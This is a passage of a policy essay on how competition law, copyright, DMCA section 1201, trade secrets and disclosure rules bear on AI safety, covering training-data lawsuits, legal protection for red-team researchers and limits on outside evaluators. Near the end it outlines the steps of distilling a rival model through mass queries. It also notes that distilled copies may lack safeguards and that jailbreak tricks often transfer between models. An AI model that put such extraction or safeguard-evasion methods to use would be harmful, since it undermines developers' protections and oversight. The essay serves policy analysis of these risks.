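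European competition law is somewhat more permissive. Companies can defend a restrictive agreement if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition in the market. They would need evidence that the framework made models safer and that a milder condition would not have worked.

A pool can also ask the US Justice Department in advance whether it would object, as the organisers of DVD pools did in the 1990s. In those cases, the department took reassurance from each member's freedom to license its own patents separately. If a pool set a safety condition, that freedom would create a loophole, because a company the pool had turned away could approach the members one by one. If the members all agreed to refuse, their agreement would look much more like a boycott.

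## Copyright: training data and access for safety researchers

Probably no one owns copyright in a model's parameters, but authors and publishers clearly own much of the text, music and film that developers train on. If developers need permission to use this material, its owners have some control over AI development, and a government could try to use that control to promote safety. Copyright law also affects people who test AI systems, because the US ban on breaking digital locks has no general exception for researchers.

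### How training copies works

To train a language model, a developer collects text by downloading web pages, buying books or, in some cases, taking files from pirate libraries. Software removes duplicates and splits the text into short pieces called tokens. The model then predicts each token from the ones before it, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce its errors.

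The developer copies the text when it downloads it, stores a cleaned version and loads that version for training. It is harder to say whether the finished model is also a copy. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) found that one of Meta's Llama models had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter book, but it found far less memorisation of most of the books it tested.

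In the United States, developers who copy without permission rely on fair use. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user copied and the effect on the market for the original.

### American courts disagree about fair use

Two federal judges in California ruled on AI training in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup decided that training on books was fair use because Anthropic used them to train a model to write something new. He also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought. But Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and kept them in a permanent library, which he did not accept as fair use.

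Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, which had also downloaded pirated books. The authors suing Meta had offered too little evidence that its models harmed their sales. Chhabria thought that authors with better evidence could often show such training to be illegal, because a model can flood the market with competing books. Alsup had rejected this argument, comparing it to a complaint that schools teach children to write well. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) points out that such case-by-case rulings give developers and authors little guidance in advance.

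Anthropic settled the piracy claim for $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 for each of roughly 482,000 books. The settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). It covers only past conduct and does not license future training. A trial would have been riskier, since the law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, or $72 billion for all the books. Buying used copies at $10 each would have cost less than $5 million.

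The Third Circuit's decision against ROSS Intelligence in September 2026 was the first US appeals ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. ROSS wanted to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, by building a search engine that answered ordinary questions with passages from court opinions. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, describes how a contractor prepared the training data:

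1. Its staff used Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of legal points, to write questions.
2. They matched each question with four to six passages from court opinions.
3. They labelled each passage as great, good, topical or irrelevant.
4. The contractor produced about 25,000 of these memos, and ROSS trained its program on them.

The lower court had found that ROSS infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes. The appeals court agreed that this was not fair use, because ROSS used them for a very similar purpose and aimed to compete directly with Westlaw.

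ROSS's program did not generate new text, so a chatbot case could still come out differently. Madigan (2026) nevertheless treats the ruling as a warning in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, which lobbies for rights holders. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's treatment of merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in very few ways. That objection is fairly strong for short headnotes that closely follow a judge's own words, but it would rarely help a company that trained on novels.

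The ruling does not bind courts in California or New York, where many of the largest AI cases are. Copyright owners had filed over 80 AI cases by February 2026 (Copyright Alliance, 2026), and they filed eight more in November (Harfield, 2026). Suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft are still pending. By the end of October, the New York Times's case had reached summary judgment, the stage at which a judge can decide a case without a trial (ARL, 2026).

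### Rules in other countries

Other countries have written specific exceptions for text and data mining, the use of software to find patterns in large collections of material:

| Place | Research | Commercial training |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Fair use, case by case | Fair use, case by case |
| European Union | Legal for research organisations with lawful access to the material; owners cannot opt out | Legal with lawful access, unless the owner has opted out |
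| United Kingdom | Legal for non-commercial research with lawful access | Generally needs permission |
| Japan | Legal for data analysis, unless it unreasonably harms the owner | Same rule |

These rules are less clear than the table suggests. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to a European Commission consultation, says that Europe has no agreed standard for opting out and that developers do not respect existing tools such as robots.txt, a file websites use to ask automated visitors to stay away. It also says the research exception is too uncertain and too narrow.

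In November 2025, two European courts disagreed about whether an AI model contains copies of the works it was trained on. London's High Court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion does not, so offering it in Britain did not breach the rules on infringing copies. Getty Images, which brought the case, had dropped its claim about the training itself because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they had memorised. A developer can avoid a country's rules on training by training elsewhere, but it can still be sued for selling the model in that country if the courts there count the model as a copy.

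### Evidence that copyright affects investment and research

The cable company Cablevision planned to let customers record television programmes on its servers instead of on a box at home. Film studios and broadcasters sued, but in August 2008 an appeals court in New York decided that the customers, not Cablevision, made the recordings. The ruling also reduced the legal risk for other companies that stored customers' files online.

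Josh Lerner's *The Impact of Copyright Policy Changes on Venture Capital Investment in Cloud Computing Companies* (2011) compared venture funding for American and European cloud computing companies before and after the ruling. American companies received an estimated $728 million to $1.3 billion more over two and a half years than they would have without the ruling.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies and had an interest in the result, funded the study. The comparison also has weaknesses. The financial crisis worsened weeks after the ruling and may have affected the two regions differently, and Amazon and other American companies were already building large cloud businesses. The ruling probably encouraged some investment, but the estimate could easily include growth that had other causes.

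Handke, Guibault and Vallbé (2015) compared academic publications across countries in *Is Europe Falling Behind in Data Mining?* and found that data mining made up a significantly smaller share of research where it required copyright owners' express consent. Among the countries that required consent, data mining was rarer in those with a stronger rule of law, which suggests that researchers avoided it partly because they took copyright seriously.

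Countries with permissive rules may also have better-funded computer science departments, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of the same country before and after a change in the law. Still, both studies are consistent with the idea that copyright matters most when an activity is mostly copying. They do not show whether the affected projects were protective or dangerous.

### Would stricter copyright slow dangerous AI?

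Copyright makes some training data more expensive, but the cost has little to do with how dangerous the model is. A model that writes romance novels needs a lot of protected fiction, but one that breaks into computers can be trained on open-source code and the US government's database of software flaws, which is free to use. Copyright also does not cover facts or methods, so a developer can pay someone to explain a dangerous technique in new words.

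ROSS told the appeals court that fair use for AI training was "paramount" to national security, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026). The court called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". A court that took the same approach would probably give little weight to the argument that a model was too dangerous to train.

Stricter rules would also favour rich developers. A $10 million licence for a collection of books would take up half the budget of a startup with $20 million to spend on a tool for detecting AI misuse, but only 1% of the budget of a laboratory with $1 billion. Large companies already buy data on this scale. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, the newspaper's owner, could be worth more than $250 million over five years.

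Lawsuits can have the same effect before a court rules. ROSS closed in early 2021 and said that Thomson Reuters' lawsuit had kept it from raising money. ROSS's search tool posed no obvious danger. Thomson Reuters, meanwhile, trained an AI search function on its own headnotes.

Developers can also replace protected works. Microsoft trained its early Phi models partly on textbooks and exercises that another AI system had written. Models can learn to program by attempting tasks that a computer checks, which requires few books or articles. If licences became very expensive, developers would have more reason to use these methods or to train in Japan. Licence costs could still delay some models, but they would affect models that depend on human writing more than those trained mainly to write code.

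A more targeted approach is to withhold particular dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for several models. This greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject without noticeably reducing their other abilities. Journal publishers could similarly refuse to license the most dangerous biology papers for training. But many papers carry open licences, and a court might rule that training on the others is fair use. A legal duty for developers to filter such material would work better, because it would not depend on who owned the papers.

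A ruling against a developer could have a much larger effect. US courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, and if a court treated a model as an infringing copy, the developer might have to train a replacement on licensed data. Retraining could take months, but it would delay the model's defensive uses as well as its dangerous ones.

### Paying authors through an intermediary

*Market Design for AI* argues that neither free use nor strict copyright would give authors enough reason to produce good work. Free use pays them nothing. Strict copyright lets them charge, but an AI company that is one of very few buyers can keep the price too low.

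A simpler calculation than the one by Dai and colleagues shows why. Suppose an author can produce *e* units of work at a total cost of e²/2, and each unit is worth $10 to the AI company. If the company pays a price *p* per unit, the author produces *p* units, because the cost of one more unit is then equal to the price. The company's profit is

(10 − p) × p.

This is highest at a price of $5, so the author produces five units. Ten units would be best for the two of them together, because each extra unit is worth producing until it costs $10.

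In the full model, the most original authors lose most because the company prefers data typical of what people write. Dai and colleagues call this an "originality penalty". They also describe a "curse of precision", in which a good model leads more people to write with AI, which makes their work more alike, so the next model learns from worse data.

Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that negotiates for all the authors and divides the payment according to what each one's work contributes. In their model, this gives authors the right incentives. The model assumes that the intermediary knows what each author's work is worth and acts in the authors' interest, and Dai and colleagues do not present the proposal as a finished policy.

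The proposal concerns creative work, not safety, but an intermediary that controlled a large share of the available data could also set safety conditions, such as charging developers less if they let outside experts test their models. The intermediary would have more influence than a single publisher, but it would face the same competition law problems as a patent pool that refused licences on safety grounds. Its members would lose money whenever it turned a developer away, so they might prefer to drop the safety conditions.

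### Permission to train in exchange for safety duties

A legislature could set the conditions itself. The EU's AI Act already links copyright with some transparency by requiring developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting copyright opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training data. In the United States, the proposed TRAIN Act would let copyright owners demand records showing whether a developer had used their works. If the developer failed to comply, a court would presume that it had copied the works. These rules mainly help owners enforce their rights, but outside researchers could also use the published information to look for dangerous material in training data.

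A more ambitious law could protect developers from lawsuits over training as long as they tested their models for dangerous capabilities and gave independent evaluators access. Suppose these duties cost $30 million a year. Over 20 years, at the 8% discount rate used earlier, they would cost about $295 million in today's money. A developer that stood to lose $5 billion in copyright lawsuits would accept the offer if it thought its chance of losing was above 5.9%:

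$295 million ÷ $5 billion = 0.059.

A small company with $100 million at stake would refuse the offer even if it was certain to lose. The offer would therefore appeal most to companies that had trained on the most protected material. These probably include many developers of the most capable models, so the offer would be better targeted at danger than copyright rules usually are.

However, the incentive exists only while the law is uncertain or unfavourable to developers. If the Supreme Court decided that training was fair use, developers would already have the protection and could ignore the offer. Developers can also reduce the risk by buying books lawfully, at least under Alsup's reasoning.

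Authors would also have good reason to object, since they would give up possible compensation for the sake of somebody else's safety testing. A levy on developers could compensate them, though the levy Creative Commons proposes has a different purpose, which is to support openly available information. The TRIPS treaty would be another obstacle, because it permits copyright exceptions only in "certain special cases" that do not unreasonably harm owners.

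A country could instead make the safety duties a condition of selling the model there. The AI Act's preamble takes a similar approach to copyright, stating that developers that sell models in Europe must respect European copyright rules wherever they train, so that none gains an advantage in that market from weaker rules elsewhere. Such a safety rule would still apply if a court ruled that all training was legal, so a government that can pass one has little need to use copyright.

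### The US ban on breaking digital locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 generally forbids bypassing a technical measure, such as encryption, that controls access to a copyrighted work. The ban can apply even to someone who wants to use the work legally. Wilful violations for financial gain are crimes.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. An existing exemption lets researchers test computer programs in good faith for security flaws. But a model's biased answers or dangerous advice may not be security flaws in the usual sense.

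In 2023 Jonathan Weiss asked the Copyright Office for a Section 1201 exemption for research into bias in generative AI. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Section 1201 NPRM Includes Petitions for New Exemptions* (2023) reports that the exemption would also have covered sharing findings and methods. The request grew into a broader proposal for research on AI "trustworthiness". NTIA, the US telecommunications agency that the Copyright Office must consult, supported the proposal.

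The Librarian of Congress refused the proposed exemption for AI security research in October 2024, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Register of Copyrights had concluded that researchers' problems came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201 of the Copyright Act. A company can close a researcher's account for breaking its terms of use, and a copyright exemption would not require the company to reopen it.

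The refusal was only a partial defeat. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, in *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, welcomes the Office's clarification that the research methods under discussion do not violate section 1201. A researcher threatened with a lawsuit can cite that view, although it does not bind a court. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register also acknowledged that many of the concerns people had raised were outside the Librarian's authority and might be matters for Congress or other agencies.

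The next set of exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) gives 7 December 2026 as the deadline for supporters' evidence on new exemptions, with opponents' comments due in February 2027 and replies in March. The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which will go through a full review. Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, says the new proposals include ones on captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games and repair, but he names none on testing AI.

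Two of the exemptions due for renewal cover text and data mining by academics at non-profit institutions. According to Gayed, the Office has confirmed that these academics may break digital locks to compile AI training data. They therefore have clearer permission to break a lock to train a model than to test one for bias.

Companies are also using section 1201 to stop automated collection of data from websites. Google sued SerpApi for copying its search results, but a judge dismissed the case in July 2026 and allowed Google to file again, according to Techdirt's *dmca 1201*. Reddit has sued SerpApi and the AI search company Perplexity on similar grounds. Stoltz (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *Anti-Circumvention Laws Raise the Cost of Knowledge* that such claims make it harder for researchers and journalists to analyse large amounts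 of online material. Those affected could include people investigating how AI-generated propaganda spreads.

### A safe harbour for independent evaluators

A safe harbour is a rule or promise that protects people from legal action if they meet certain conditions. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) ask AI companies to make two promises to independent researchers. The first is not to sue people who test their models in good faith and report problems responsibly. The second is to protect these researchers' access to their accounts, either by letting an independent body approve researchers in advance or by offering a fair appeal. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

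The second promise addresses the problem that the Register identified. Neither promise would protect researchers from every risk, though:

| Risk to a researcher | Exemption from section 1201 | Company's safe harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit for breaking a digital lock | Protects | Protects against that company only |
| Lawsuit for breaking terms of use | No protection | Protects |
| Closed account | No protection | Protects if the company promises this |
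| Prosecution for unauthorised computer access | No protection | Helps show that the company gave permission |

The US Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main computer crime law. That policy does not clearly cover tests of AI models for bias or dangerous advice, and it does not prevent private lawsuits. Congress could fill these gaps by protecting good-faith AI safety testing from both prosecution and private lawsuits.

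The effect on small evaluators could be large. Suppose a non-profit group has a budget of $500,000 and sees a 5% chance that testing a company's model will lead to a lawsuit costing $2 million to defend. The expected cost is $100,000, a fifth of its budget, and being sued would bankrupt it. The group may well test something else instead. Legal protection removes this risk without a subsidy, and unlike a change to the rules on training data, it helps safety research specifically.

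Attackers could claim to be researchers, just as companies could describe ordinary inventions as safety inventions to get a longer patent. The law could limit this abuse by requiring researchers to protect users' data, report serious flaws to the developer before publishing them and avoid causing real damage. It should not let the developer decide who counts as a legitimate researcher, because the developer could then exclude its critics.

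Legal protection also does not give researchers access to what companies keep secret. A researcher with an ordinary account can test how a model answers, but usually cannot inspect its parameters, training data or unreleased versions. A safe harbour would protect researchers who study what they can already access, but companies would show them more only if a separate legal duty required it or they chose to.

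## Trade secrets: what AI companies keep to themselves

AI companies control what outsiders see mainly because they can sell access to a model without handing it over. A customer sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the model's parameters, training data or training method. A drug company, by contrast, has to sell the pill itself, which a rival can analyse. Trade secret protection also requires no application or human inventor, so a company can protect a training method that an AI system found on its own.

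Suppose, as before, that a training method would earn $100 million a year for five years, and that a patent on it would take three years to arrive. The patent is worth about $142 million. If the company keeps the method secret instead, with a 20% chance each year that rivals discover it and wipe out the income, secrecy is worth

$100 million × (0.8 ÷ 1.08)ᵗ, summed from t = 1 to t = 5,

or about $222 million. The patent is the better choice only if the yearly chance of discovery is above about 34%.

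Besides training methods, companies withhold details about their training data and safety teams. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a zero on disclosure of how it acquired the training data for two of its 2025 models, because the company named only broad sources such as the public internet. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one developer declined to describe its safety teams or say how many people worked on them, calling the information "company confidential".

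A company that hides how to build a dangerous capability slows its spread. But if it hides a safety method, or an incident in which its model did something dangerous, other developers can't learn from it. Trade secret law treats these cases the same, since it protects any information that is valuable because it is secret.

### What inventors did without patents

Secrecy can also influence what people invent. Moser (2003) studied this in *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?*, using the catalogues of two world fairs, in London in 1851 and Philadelphia in 1876. The catalogues list nearly 33,000 exhibits, many of them unpatented. Moser could therefore compare northern European countries with patent laws to the few without them: Switzerland in both years, Denmark in 1851 and the Netherlands in 1876.

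Petra Moser found no evidence that patent laws increased the amount of innovation. Switzerland, which had no patents, brought the second-highest number of exhibits per person to the 1851 exhibition in London. But countries without patents specialised in different things. A quarter of their exhibits in 1851 were scientific instruments, compared with at most a seventh elsewhere, and they showed less machinery. After the Netherlands abolished patents in 1869, food processing rose from 11% of Dutch exhibits to 37%.

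Instruments and food recipes were easier to keep secret than machines, which a buyer could take apart. British inventors had patented about 10% of the instruments they showed in 1851, but close to 40% of the manufacturing machinery. (*Determinants of Creativity and Innovation*, a later summary of this research, puts the machinery figure at 20%.) *Innovation without Patents* (Moser, 2012) adds that chemists turned to patents in the late nineteenth century, when advances such as the periodic table made it easier to work out what was in a rival's product.

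Three countries are a small sample, and Switzerland had a long tradition of making watches and other precise instruments. The Dutch figures are more convincing because they compare the same country before and after a change in the law, though Dutch companies could also have been copying foreign food inventions that they no longer had to pay for. Still, the pattern fits AI well. If patents offer little protection, companies have more reason to work on things they can hide, such as a better training method. They have less reason to work on a shared system for warning other developers about attacks, which is useless unless others know about it.

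### Stronger trade secret law: more research, fewer patents

US states used to have very different trade secret laws. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law published in 1979, strengthened protection in most of the states that adopted it. Virginia, for example, stopped requiring owners to show that they used the secret or intended to. States adopted the Act at different times, starting in 1981, so economists can compare companies that were more and less exposed to it.

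*Law and Innovation* (Png, 2017) found that the Act was associated with 3.2% more research spending at the average pharmaceutical company and 3.1% more at the average maker of computers and office equipment, with no significant change for soap or industrial machinery. *Secrecy and Patents* (Png, 2017) estimates that companies obtained 38.6% fewer patents one year after the Act, with smaller effects later. States might have adopted the Act in response to changes in patenting, so Png used their adoption of three other uniform laws to help rule this out. The fall is surprisingly large for a single year, and its size is less certain than its direction.

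The inventions that companies stopped disclosing were mostly methods. Ganglmair and Reimers (2019), in *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation*, used about 1.45 million patents to compare products with processes, which customers rarely see. Stronger secrecy law disproportionately reduced patents on processes, a category that includes training a model. In their simulations, stronger secrecy can still benefit innovation overall if it prompts enough new research, especially in industries where, unlike in AI, inventions seldom build on one another.

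Congress added a federal right to sue over trade secrets in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Hussinger's *Did the Defend Trade Secrets Act Spur the Reliance on Trade Secrets?* (2026) found that service industries declared more trade secrets afterwards. Companies filed more than 1,500 federal trade secret cases in 2025, a record, according to Steptoe's *Trade secret litigation shows no signs of slowing* (2026).

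### Employees who change jobs

Employees who leave a company still remember what they learned there. Some US courts let a company stop a former employee from taking a job at a rival if the work would "inevitably" reveal its secrets. The best-known case concerned William Redmond, a PepsiCo manager who accepted a job at Quaker, another drinks company, in 1994. He had never agreed not to work for a competitor, but a court kept him out of the job for about five months.

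Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay (2018), in *Trade secrets and innovation*, studied this doctrine using difference-in-differences and data on 353,889 inventors from 1976 to 2003. After a state's courts accepted it, inventors there produced 4–6% fewer patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. The effect was no longer statistically significant after five years. Companies kept some inventions secret instead of patenting them, but this probably does not explain the whole decline. Inventors may also have had less reason to impress other employers who could no longer hire them. The study's estimate from comparing whole states is much larger, about 25%, but it is unreliable because states whose courts rejected the doctrine show an equally large fall.

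Noncompete agreements, in which employees promise not to join or start a competing company, have a similar purpose. *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) examined changes in state law from 1991 to 2014. When a state made these agreements easier to enforce, companies invested more in research, but citation-weighted patents fell by 16–18% on average. Patents that drew on other companies' knowledge fell twice as much as those that did not. Patenting also declined in pharmaceuticals and medical devices, where companies patent nearly everything, so a switch to secrecy cannot fully explain the decline.

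Reinmuth and Rockall, writing in ProMarket, report a similar decline of 14% within five years, and of 32% in young technology fields. The share of inventors who changed employers fell by 31%.

California, where many of the largest AI developers are based, rejects both noncompetes and the inevitable disclosure doctrine. Researchers there can move between AI companies and take their general know-how with them. If California reversed these rules, dangerous capabilities might spread more slowly, but so would knowledge about safety, and employees who objected to their company's conduct would find it harder to leave. All these studies measure innovation with patents, which some leading AI developers hardly use, so the effect on AI could be much larger or smaller.

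### How quickly rivals catch up

Secrecy about capabilities improves safety only if it delays rivals for long enough to matter. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons step by step before answering. OpenAI hid the full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with similar performance, and published its parameters and a description of its training. In April 2026 DeepSeek said its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Even if the true gap were twice DeepSeek's own estimate, secrecy would be delaying rivals by a year at most.

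Rivals can discover a method independently, hire people who know it or read published research. They can also use distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs:

1. The rival sends the stronger model a large number of questions.
2. It records the answers, along with any reasoning it can see.
3. It removes answers that are wrong or unhelpful.
4. It trains its own model to give similar answers.

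Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, can be very cheap. In 2023 researchers at Stanford trained a model called Alpaca on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model, for less than $600 in total. Alpaca copied the OpenAI model's style better than its knowledge, and distillation generally works best when the rival already has a good model to start from. Distillation is now done on a much larger scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. A distilled model may also lack the original's safeguards, because the rival chooses which answers to train on.

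Trade secret law offers limited help because it allows people to study a product to work out how it was made. A developer can argue that using fake accounts to do so is improper. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a US appeals court accepted that using a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website could amount to theft of a trade secret, even though anyone could look up a single quote. Such a judgment is hard to enforce against a company in China. Developers can respond faster by closing accounts and hiding their models' reasoning, but hiding the reasoning also removes information that outside researchers could use to check for deception.

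Secrecy that delays rivals by a few months can still be valuable if the developer promptly warns the people who need to prepare. Suppose a new model can find flaws in banking software, and a rival will release a downloadable model with the same ability six months later. If banks need four months to fix the flaws, they will finish in time if they hear about the problem immediately, but not if the developer takes three months to tell them.

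### How computer security learned to disclose

Software companies once made many of the arguments for secrecy that AI companies make now. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace the opposing view to 1883, when the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They acknowledge that hiding a system's design makes an attack harder. But a company that relies on this may leave flaws in place, and an attacker can find them even if the design is never published.

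In the late 1980s and 1990s, researchers began sharing flaws on mailing lists, often against companies' wishes. Conflicts continued for years. In 2005 Cisco had the pages about a flaw in its routers torn out of a conference handbook, then went to court to stop the researcher Michael Lynn from spreading the details. Most of the field eventually settled on coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher first tells the company privately, gives it time to fix the flaw and then publishes. Google's security researchers normally allow 90 days. Many companies now pay outsiders who report flaws.

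These norms developed without a law that forced companies to publish everything, which is encouraging for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic already cooperate in a similar way. They have tested each other's models, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* quotes Anthropic's explanation that "no single research team" can explore every useful idea for a test.

The comparison has limits, though. A programmer can usually repair a software flaw, and publishing it afterwards does little harm. Nobody knows how to make an AI model refuse every dangerous request, so a 90-day deadline could pass without a fix, and a trick that gets past one model's refusals often works on others. If a test reveals that a model can give useful instructions for making a biological weapon, there will never be a good time to publish the instructions, but it is much safer to publish the fact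 that the model can give them.

### What current laws let companies withhold

New laws on advanced AI require developers to disclose some safety information but make exceptions for trade secrets:

| Law | What can stay hidden from the public | Deadline for reporting serious incidents to the government |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Passages in safety documents that would reveal trade secrets or endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
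| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Trade secrets and sensitive security information in safety documents | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Technical documents that regulators can request but must keep confidential | "Without undue delay" |

SB 53 does not let a large developer keep its whole safety framework secret. A developer that removes a passage must describe what kind of information is missing and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the full version for five years. This makes it harder to use a vague claim of confidentiality to hide an embarrassing test result. But the developer decides what to remove, and a reader can't check whether the stated reason is true.

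Incident reports remain largely private. California exempts them from its public records law and plans to publish only anonymous summaries once a year. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents and the steps taken to correct them. Those reports also go to regulators first. Another developer whose model has the weakness that caused an incident may hear nothing about it for months.

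Employees can reveal some of what companies leave out. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a person may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. This does not help much if the company is doing something dangerous but legal. SB 53 goes further and protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the company has broken no law. However, it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks, and only reports to the authorities or to certain people within the company, not to the press.

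Contracts can also stop people from saying things they would otherwise be legally free to say. Small software companies relied more on nondisclosure agreements after *Alice*, and AI companies use them too. In May 2024 OpenAI said it would release most former employees from agreements not to criticise it, after news reports that they could have lost their vested shares for refusing to sign.

### What outside evaluators can publish

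Anthropic and OpenAI have recently given outside evaluators access to information they do not publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. It says some safety information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. METR can see this information and publish its conclusions.

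Six METR employees work under this arrangement. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their publications. However, it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside organisations test early versions of its models before release, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. The GPT-5 tests covered areas such as deception and offensive hacking.

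METR limits the damage from redactions by telling readers when withheld information matters to its conclusions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The report states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where it says so. Similarly, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) tries to mark conclusions that depend on private evidence. METR had seen five passages that were missing from the public version of the Anthropic report it was reviewing. Readers therefore don't have to rely on the company alone, though they still have to trust METR.

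A disagreement over a single number shows why this access is valuable. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report put its central estimate just below two and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that research was 1.97 times as fast. The public statement was technically consistent with this, but it was more reassuring than the evidence.

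### A split rule for capabilities and safety

A legislature could protect secrets about how to build capable models while requiring companies to disclose what they learn about danger. The United States has done something similar with pesticides since 1978. The public can see the results of tests on a pesticide's safety and its effects on living things, but the government generally keeps the manufacturing process secret. Monsanto objected that disclosing its data took its property without payment. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property, but found that a company has no claim to compensation if it submits data knowing that the government may publish it. The government might owe compensation only for data it had earlier promised to keep confidential. An AI law should therefore announce its disclosure rules in advance and apply them to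 new information.

For AI, a capability secret could mean information about how to build, train or run a more capable model. A safety finding could mean evidence about whether a model can cause serious harm, has done so or can get around its safeguards. The line would then run between how a company made a model and what the model does:

| Information | Rule | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, training code and efficient ways to use computing power | The company may keep it secret | Evaluators who need it, in confidence |
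| Results of tests for dangerous capabilities | The company must disclose them | The public, without details that would help an attacker |
| A serious incident | The company must report it | Regulators within days, then other affected developers, then the public |
| A way around a model's safeguards | The company must report it | Affected developers first, and the public only if this is safe |
| A method for making models safer | The company may keep it secret but gets a reward for publishing it | Everyone, once the company publishes it |

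Companies need a reward for publishing safety methods because forcing them to publish could lead them to develop fewer. Suppose a method costs $40 million to develop. It saves the company $30 million in losses from misuse and brings in $20 million from customers who consider its rivals less safe. The company gains $10 million if it keeps the method secret. If it has to publish, rivals adopt the method, the extra business disappears and the company loses $10 million. If publishing is voluntary, the company will publish only for a reward of more than $20 million, since it could earn $10 million by keeping the method secret.

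A company can disclose test results without handing over its product, but a duty to publish bad results gives it a reason not to look for them. The law would therefore also have to require the tests or let independent evaluators choose them. It could also treat companies more leniently for incidents they report promptly than for those they conceal.

Some information will fit both definitions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, grew partly out of safety research and then helped turn language models into popular commercial products. Anthropic's research speed is a commercial secret and also a warning sign that AI could soon advance faster than people can oversee it. The company could publish its research speed and keep the tools behind it secret. A new training method is harder to separate into a public part and a secret part,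 which is another reason to reward publication rather than require it.

Companies would also have an incentive to describe embarrassing findings as capability secrets. The regulator should see the full text and require the company to justify each redaction. An independent evaluator could state publicly whether the redacted passages change the conclusions, as METR does. Officials would also need to be careful about what they keep secret, since wartime secrecy orders covered defensive technologies such as radar as well as weapons.

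The rule would work best for incidents and test results, where the government needs facts that a company already has. It would do less to keep capabilities from spreading, because competitors would still hire each other's staff and distil each other's models, and a developer that publishes its parameters gives up most of its secrecy voluntarily. A foreign developer could also read the published findings without disclosing any of its own. It would learn which dangers to test for and which safeguards had failed, but the rule would not require anyone to show it how to build a more capable model.

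## Designing a reward for AI safety inventions, and buying out dangerous ones

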